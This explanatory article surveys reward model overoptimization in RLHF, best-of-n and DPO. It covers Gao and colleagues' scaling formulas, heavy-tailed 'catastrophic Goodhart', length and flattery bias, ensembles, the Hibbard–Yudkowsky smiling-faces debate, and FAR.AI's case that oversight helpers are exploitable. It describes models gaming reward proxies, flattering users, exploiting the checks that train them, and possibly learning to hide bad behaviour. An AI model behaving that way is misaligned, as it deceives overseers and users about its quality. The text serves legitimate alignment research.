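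One was best-of-n selection, in which the language model writes n answers and the program keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. This involves no further training, and its KL divergence is ln(n) − (n − 1)/n. The other was reinforcement learning, which changes the language model itself. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in true reward followed

- d(a − bd) for best-of-n selection, and
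- d(a − b ln d) for reinforcement learning.

The coefficients a and b depend on the reward model and differ between the two methods. The first term describes the initial improvement, and the second describes how errors in the proxy reduce it.

Suppose that a = 1 and b = 0.1 for best-of-n selection, and that the proxy reward rises by 1.2 for each unit of d. (Gao and colleagues found that proxy rewards eventually grow roughly in proportion to d.)

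| d | KL divergence | Gain in proxy reward | Gain in true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2.5 | 6.25 | 3 | 1.9 |
| 5 | 25 | 6 | 2.5 |
| 7.5 | 56.25 | 9 | 1.9 |
| 10 | 100 | 12 | 0 |

The true reward peaks at d = a/(2b) = 5 and falls back to its starting value at d = 10. The proxy reward keeps rising, so a developer who looked only at the proxy would see steady progress.

These coefficients are only illustrative. Best-of-n selection would need about 200 billion answers per request to reach a KL divergence of 25. Gao and colleagues went up to 60,000 answers, a KL divergence of about 10. That experiment tested the formula beyond the data they had used to choose it, which went up to 1,000 answers.

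For reinforcement learning, a = 1 and b = 0.5 would give a peak of 1.4 at d = 2.7 and no gain at d = 7.4. The two methods can't be compared by distance alone, because reinforcement learning moves the model much further for the same improvement. When Gao and colleagues compared them at equal proxy rewards, the curves looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak.

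In these experiments, the KL penalty worked much like stopping training early. It did not raise the true reward the model reached at a given distance from the starting model. The researchers warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that under best-of-n selection and some similar methods, the average true reward has at most one turning point as selection gets stronger. If it rises and then starts to fall, stronger selection won't raise it again. A developer can therefore search for the best n by having people judge a sample of answers at several values of n.

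Removing the separate reward model doesn't solve the problem either. Direct preference optimization (DPO) does without one by training the language model directly on people's choices between answers. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested DPO and two related methods on models with 1 billion, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters that summarised Reddit posts. GPT-4 compared their summaries with ones written by people. Quality again rose and then fell as the models moved away from their starting points. In the runs with weaker penalties, it was often best after a quarter of the training data. Gao's formula for reinforcement learning fitted these results well, but a formula like the one for best-of-n selection fitted them about equally well, so the results don't show which formula is right.

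IPO, one of the three methods, trains toward a fixed margin between the preferred and rejected answers. It was less prone to the decline, and with the largest model it showed little or none. The choice of training method can therefore matter, at least over the distances the researchers tested.

### Larger reward models and more comparisons

Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models allowed a higher peak. In reinforcement learning, a was nearly the same for every size, while b fell smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the reward model's size. In the earlier example, reducing b from 0.5 to 0.4 would move the peak from d = 2.7 to d = 4.5 and raise it from 1.4 to 1.8. As long as b stays above zero, a larger reward model postpones the decline but doesn't prevent it.

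More data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Collecting four times as many comparisons improved the models, while repeating the same ones four times didn't.

True reward peaked at almost the same distance for language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger model gained less from the training because it started out better. With only two sizes tested, this is weak evidence about the much larger models now in use.

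Gao and colleagues couldn't find a clean formula for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the largest achievable gain is roughly proportional to

√(min(ln M, K)).

The developer could gain by optimizing harder while K is smaller than ln M, but once K is larger, harder optimization brings no more true reward and may reduce it. The developer should therefore let K grow only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so new data allows very little extra optimization. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise the limit by only about 40%, since ln(300,000) is about twice ln(600).

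To test the data part of the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a reward model with 70 billion parameters in place of people and trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They recorded the peak true reward each proxy allowed. For the smallest proxy, the square root of ln M explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak, compared with 57.1% for M itself. But ln M without the square root explained 99.0%, so for that proxy the experiment is better evidence that the peak grows slowly with M than that it follows the exact formula. The evidence for the square root was stronger for the larger proxies. The peak still grew slowly when the researchers added enough noise to change about a third of the labels.

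Their proof treats the rewards of different answers as independent, so comparing two answers gives no information about a third. A real reward model can learn something general from each comparison. The experiments suggest that this difference doesn't change the overall pattern much, but neither these experiments nor Gao's used human judgements as the true reward. If people prefer answers that only look correct, even a reward model that predicts their choices perfectly will train a model to produce such answers.

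### Why rare, large errors matter

Random errors alone wouldn't make the true reward fall. Suppose an answer's proxy reward U is the sum of its true value V and an independent error X, and both have normal distributions. Each extra point of U then brings, on average,

Var(V)/(Var(V) + Var(X))

extra points of V. If true values vary three times as much as errors (in terms of variance), the developer gets 0.75 points of real improvement for every point of proxy reward. This is the regressional variant of Goodhart's law, and it makes the proxy too optimistic but never harmful. Since the true reward did fall in their experiments, Gao and colleagues concluded that something else must have contributed.

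*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that the result can change completely if very large errors are more common. An error has a heavy tail if its chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential as x grows, and a light tail otherwise. The table shows the average true value of answers whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold, in an invented example where the true value V is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The light-tailed error has the same distribution as V, and the heavy-tailed error exceeds any x above 1 with probability 1/x³.

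| Proxy reward above | Average true value, light-tailed error | Average true value, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 5.1 | 0.3 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.03 |

When the error has light tails, an error of 100 is so improbable that an answer scoring above 100 most likely combines a high true value with a large error. With heavy tails, one answer in a million has an error above 100 whatever its true value, and such answers make up almost all of those scoring above 100. Mild selection still helps, but strong selection produces answers no better than average. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome "catastrophic Goodhart", although in their model the optimization achieves nothing rather than making things worse.

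A KL penalty doesn't prevent this when the proxy's error is heavy-tailed. Suppose the trained model matches the starting model except that one in 1,000 of its answers has an error above 10,000. This raises the average proxy reward by about 10. The KL divergence would be about 50,000 under the light-tailed distribution in the example, but it is only about 0.02 under the heavy-tailed one, because the starting model is much more likely to give such answers. Kwa and colleagues prove that with a heavy-tailed reward, policies exist with arbitrarily high average reward and arbitrarily small KL divergence from the starting model. If error and true value are independent and both light-tailed, and true value has no upper limit, weakening the penalty raises the true value without limit.

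Kwa and colleagues tested which case applies to two open reward models by scoring 30,000 random sequences of tokens and 16,000 texts from a chatbot. The rewards looked mostly light-tailed, though one of the tests was ambiguous. They also searched for texts with unusually high rewards. A model that gave the best text they found 1% of the time would have raised its average reward by less than 0.03 at a KL divergence of 13, so this was a poor way to game the score. But they could search only a tiny part of the possible texts, and they measured the tail of the reward, which is only indirect evidence about the tail of its errors.

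If errors are light-tailed, Gao's results need another explanation. Kwa and colleagues suggest that errors depend on an answer's true value, V. In one of their examples, V is normally distributed with variance 1, and the proxy is exactly right whenever V is above 1 or below −1. For the mediocre answers in between, its error is normally distributed with variance 4. An answer worth 10 is then far rarer than a mediocre answer with an error of 9 or more, so strong selection picks mediocre answers even though the proxy is unbiased and scores the best answers correctly.

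Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, look more closely at dependence between true value and error. When the two are jointly normal and true value varies more, strong selection still raises the true value, even if they are correlated. But in another case they construct, large errors tend to occur with low true values, and selection drives the true value down to its minimum. In that case, a lighter tail makes the true value fall faster. Doubling the threshold cuts the average true value to a quarter in one setting and to a sixteenth in a lighter-tailed one. A developer therefore can't judge a reward model's safety from the tail alone.

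Limiting the reward to a fixed range rules out heavy tails, but it can create a new mismatch. Kwa and colleagues give the example of an agent that trades shares. If its reward stops counting losses beyond a certain size, it has no reason to avoid enormous ones.

### What reward models overrate

Length is the best-documented surface feature. Gao and colleagues observed optimized models giving very long answers even when people would have preferred short ones. Longer answers are often better up to a point, and a reward model trained on ordinary answers may keep rewarding length beyond the range in its training data. Length may also correlate with quality only because informative answers tend to be longer, in which case padding an answer makes it longer but no more informative.

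Rafailov and colleagues measured how well length alone explained the reward implied by a model's training. Length explained much more of the reward for the 1-billion-parameter model than for the two larger ones, which fits the earlier finding that networks prefer simple features. Length also explained more when a strong penalty kept the model close to its starting point. They suggest that a model with limited capacity, or limited room to change, relies more on simple features.

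The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) adds agreement with the user and fabricated reasoning to the list. If the people who compare answers tend to prefer those that confirm their opinions, agreement predicts the label, and the reward model will learn to score it highly. Fabricated reasoning can also score well, because a written argument makes an answer look more careful whether or not the argument supports it. Format may affect the score too, as style and formatting did for FineWeb-Edu's filter, which also learned from ratings.

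According to the survey, a model under strong optimization can exploit several of these features together, so correcting for one may achieve little. Rafailov and colleagues tried a version of DPO that corrects for length. It did better when they adjusted the comparison for length, but quality still rose and then fell, and the correction may have made the decline worse.

### Repairing the reward

A stricter way to deal with length is to give the reward model two outputs, one for the effect of length and one for everything else, and to use only the second in training. Another is to train the reward model on pairs of answers that differ only in the content that should matter, like the edited film reviews. Both methods require someone to have identified the surface feature first, and both can remove real evidence of quality.

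An ensemble doesn't require the developer to name the feature. The developer trains several reward models and uses their lowest score, or lowers the average when they disagree. Suppose three models give a padded answer 3.0, 2.8 and 1.0, and a good short answer 2.0, 2.1 and 1.9. The average ranks the padded answer higher, but the minimum ranks the short one higher. If all three had learned to prefer length and gave the padded answer about 3, the ensemble would make the same mistake as a single model. Aouad and colleagues list ensembles among the methods that reduce overoptimization. According to the title of one study they cite, by Eisenstein and colleagues (2023), ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate" the problem. Training the reward models to disagree, as DivDis does with classifiers, might make shared mistakes less likely.

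A developer can also collect new human comparisons during training and update the reward model with them. Gao and colleagues worked out what their formula for reinforcement learning implies if the developer covers a distance d in k equal stages and trains a new reward model for each. The true reward is then higher by

b·d·ln(k).

In the example with a = 1 and b = 0.5, a single reward model leaves no gain at d = 7.4. Four stages over the same distance would give a gain of about 5.1, assuming that distances add up and that each new reward model is as reliable for the changed language model as the first was for the original. Gao and colleagues expect the formula to break down when the stages become very short, and they didn't test it. Still, it illustrates why fresh labels can be more useful than a larger set collected at the start: the new comparisons cover the kinds of answer that training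 is currently making more common, including any the reward model has begun to overrate.

Even with these methods, developers can't trust the reward as a measure of success. In experiments by Rafailov and colleagues, the implied reward's accuracy in predicting people's choices was a poor guide to the trained model's quality. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends testing the final system with new human judgements, adversarial requests and safety tests.

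### Hibbard, Yudkowsky and the tiny smiling faces

A more accurate reward model postpones the decline, but would a good enough one prevent it? This question is older than RLHF. In 2001 Bill Hibbard proposed training simple machines to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language. What these machines learned would then be built into more intelligent machines as their basic values, so that human happiness would reward them and unhappiness would punish them.

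Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, objected that such a machine might fill the galaxy with microscopic pictures of smiling faces. Hibbard replied that by the time anyone could build a superintelligence, they could also build a recogniser more accurate than any person. He argued that the recogniser would certainly not mistake a tiny picture for a happy person, because people can easily tell the difference.

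*Magical Categories* (Yudkowsky, 2008) argues that labelled examples don't determine how to classify something unlike all of them. Suppose the training set contains photographs of smiles, frowns, cats and boats. One rule counts only smiles on living human faces, and another also counts microscopic models of smiling faces. Both rules fit every label, so the labels can't correct a machine that learns the wrong one. Which one it learns depends on how it generalises. There are 2^65,536 possible black-and-white images of 256 by 256 pixels, and 2^(2^65,536) ways to divide them into two classes, so an enormous number of rules fit any realistic training set.

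This is the underspecification problem that D'Amour and colleagues later measured, but Yudkowsky adds a reason to expect the machine's rule to differ from ours. People reject the microscopic face because they know what they wanted the machine to do, and that judgement draws on many values that played no part in labelling ordinary photographs. The rejection therefore feels like an obvious fact about smiles, even though it depends on what people want.

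He also argues that a perfect recogniser of smiles wouldn't be enough. While the machine was weak, it could produce smiles only by pleasing people, so it would seem to work. Once it was powerful enough, it could get more smiles by fixing people's faces in place. In 2004 Hibbard changed his proposal so that people's expressions of agreement would refine the definition of happiness. Yudkowsky replied that the machine could then produce things that resemble people expressing agreement.

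Later critics answer that large language models do classify such cases as people would. A current model won't classify a microscopic picture of a smile as a happy person, though probably nobody labelled that example for it. Pretraining on human writing makes it generalise much more like a person than Yudkowsky expected of a classifier. This is a strong reply to the claim about labels, and it supports Hibbard's prediction that recognisers would become good enough to make distinctions that are easy for people.

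Asking a recogniser about tiny smiling faces doesn't show what happens when another system optimizes against it. The question tests one odd case chosen in advance, but optimization favours whichever cases score highest. Suppose a recogniser is wrong about one in a million of the outputs a model might produce, and scores those above any good output. A test on 10,000 random outputs would find no mistake 99% of the time. But a program that generated a million outputs and kept the highest-scoring one would pick a mistake about 63% of the time. A richer recogniser makes such mistakes rarer, but the developer still needs to know how rare they are relative to the number of outputs searched.

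If the reward model gives flattery a high score, training will make a language model flatter more, even if the language model can tell flattery from help. To benefit from that ability, the developer has to use the language model's judgments in the reward, where they come under the same optimization pressure as any other proxy.

### Are helper models exploitable by default?

In *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI argues that this pressure is a general concern. Most plans for making a powerful AI system safe use other models, which the article calls helpers, to train or check it. A reward model is one example. If the main system can exploit its helper's mistakes, the plan may fail even if the helper is accurate on ordinary inputs.

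The risk depends on how much the main system gains from such mistakes and how easily it can find them. FAR.AI rates the risk high for a learned reward, because the main system is trained to raise the helper's score. It rates the risk low to medium for imitation, where the main system only copies examples of human behaviour, but that method reaches only about human ability. It also gives a low to medium rating to a tool that inspects the finished system, because the tool's verdict doesn't feed back into training. If developers repeatedly change the training until the tool finds nothing wrong, some of the pressure to exploit its mistakes returns. These ratings are FAR.AI's judgement, not measurements.

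The article argues that helpers will have exploitable mistakes because, to FAR.AI's knowledge, no machine-learning system with a non-trivial task had ever withstood a well-resourced attack. Image classifiers were still vulnerable after nearly a decade of research. One leading defence guaranteed the right answer for 77.8% of images when an attacker could make extremely small changes, while the best ordinary classifier correctly classified 91.0% of unaltered images. The guarantee covered only 54.6% of images when the changes could be three times as large, though still invisible to people.

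FAR.AI's main evidence that these weaknesses persist as systems become more capable comes from the board game Go. The Go program KataGo plays better than any human. Wang and colleagues (2022) trained an adversary solely to beat it, using less than 14% of the computing used to train KataGo, and the adversary won 97% of its games. Its strategy also worked against two other strong programs, ELF OpenGo and Leela Zero.

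Searching more made KataGo harder to beat, but the attack still worked when it examined up to 10 million positions for a move, far more than it needs for superhuman play. Go programs should be especially hard to attack, because they train to win against an opponent, which includes resisting attack, and they search through possible moves instead of relying on a network's initial output. KataGo performed extremely well on average but still had a weakness that ordinary opponents never exposed.

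Later attempts to defend Go AIs against this attack have had limited success. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, tested training on hand-made examples of the attack, repeated rounds of training against new adversaries, and a different kind of network. Some of these defences stopped the original attack, but newly trained adversaries beat all of them.

In 2023 FAR.AI estimated a 20% chance that the problem would be solved before transformative AI (AI that changes society profoundly) arrived, a 45% chance that it would be solved afterward, and a 35% chance that it never would be. It would count the problem as solved if nobody could exploit AI systems in practice to cause a catastrophe, even if lesser weaknesses remained.

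Critics reply that the reward model in RLHF only has to be right about the answers the language model currently tends to give, so it doesn't need to withstand every attack. When training begins to exploit a mistake, bad answers become common, people see them in the next round of comparisons, and the updated reward model stops rewarding them. On this view, a fragile reward model makes training more expensive because it needs more human labels, but it doesn't make the result unsafe. They add that larger models seem to need fewer labels, and that RLHF has made chatbots more useful and less toxic in practice. Some also expected DPO to avoid the problem because it doesn't use a reward model, but the results of Rafailov and colleagues are evidence against that.

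How well the reply works depends on how many of the reward model's mistakes each new label corrects. A modest supply of labels will keep up with training if each one corrects a whole class of mistakes. If each corrects only a few, people may have to label so many answers that the reward model saves them no work. The Go results suggest that repairs can generalise poorly. However, a Go adversary trains for as long as it needs against a fixed opponent, while a developer using RLHF can pause after a little training and collect new labels before continuing.

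The supply of labels may also become a problem when developers want a model to do things that people can't. Much of RLHF so far has brought out abilities that the language model already had from pretraining, which takes relatively little optimization. Teaching a new ability may take far more, and the answers would be harder for people to judge. Defenders of FAR.AI's view expect that training would then exploit the reward model faster than people can correct it.

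The two sides also disagree about how much harm an exploited reward model would do. Critics expect mostly useless answers, which would appear early and give companies a strong commercial reason to fix them. The other side worries that rewarding bad behaviour even for a while could establish it in the model, and that later corrections might teach the model to hide the behaviour instead of removing it. A developer can reduce that risk by returning the language model to an earlier version whenever people find a fault in the reward model, then repeating the training stage with a corrected reward model. This takes more labels and computing, but the final model never trains on rewards already known to be wrong.
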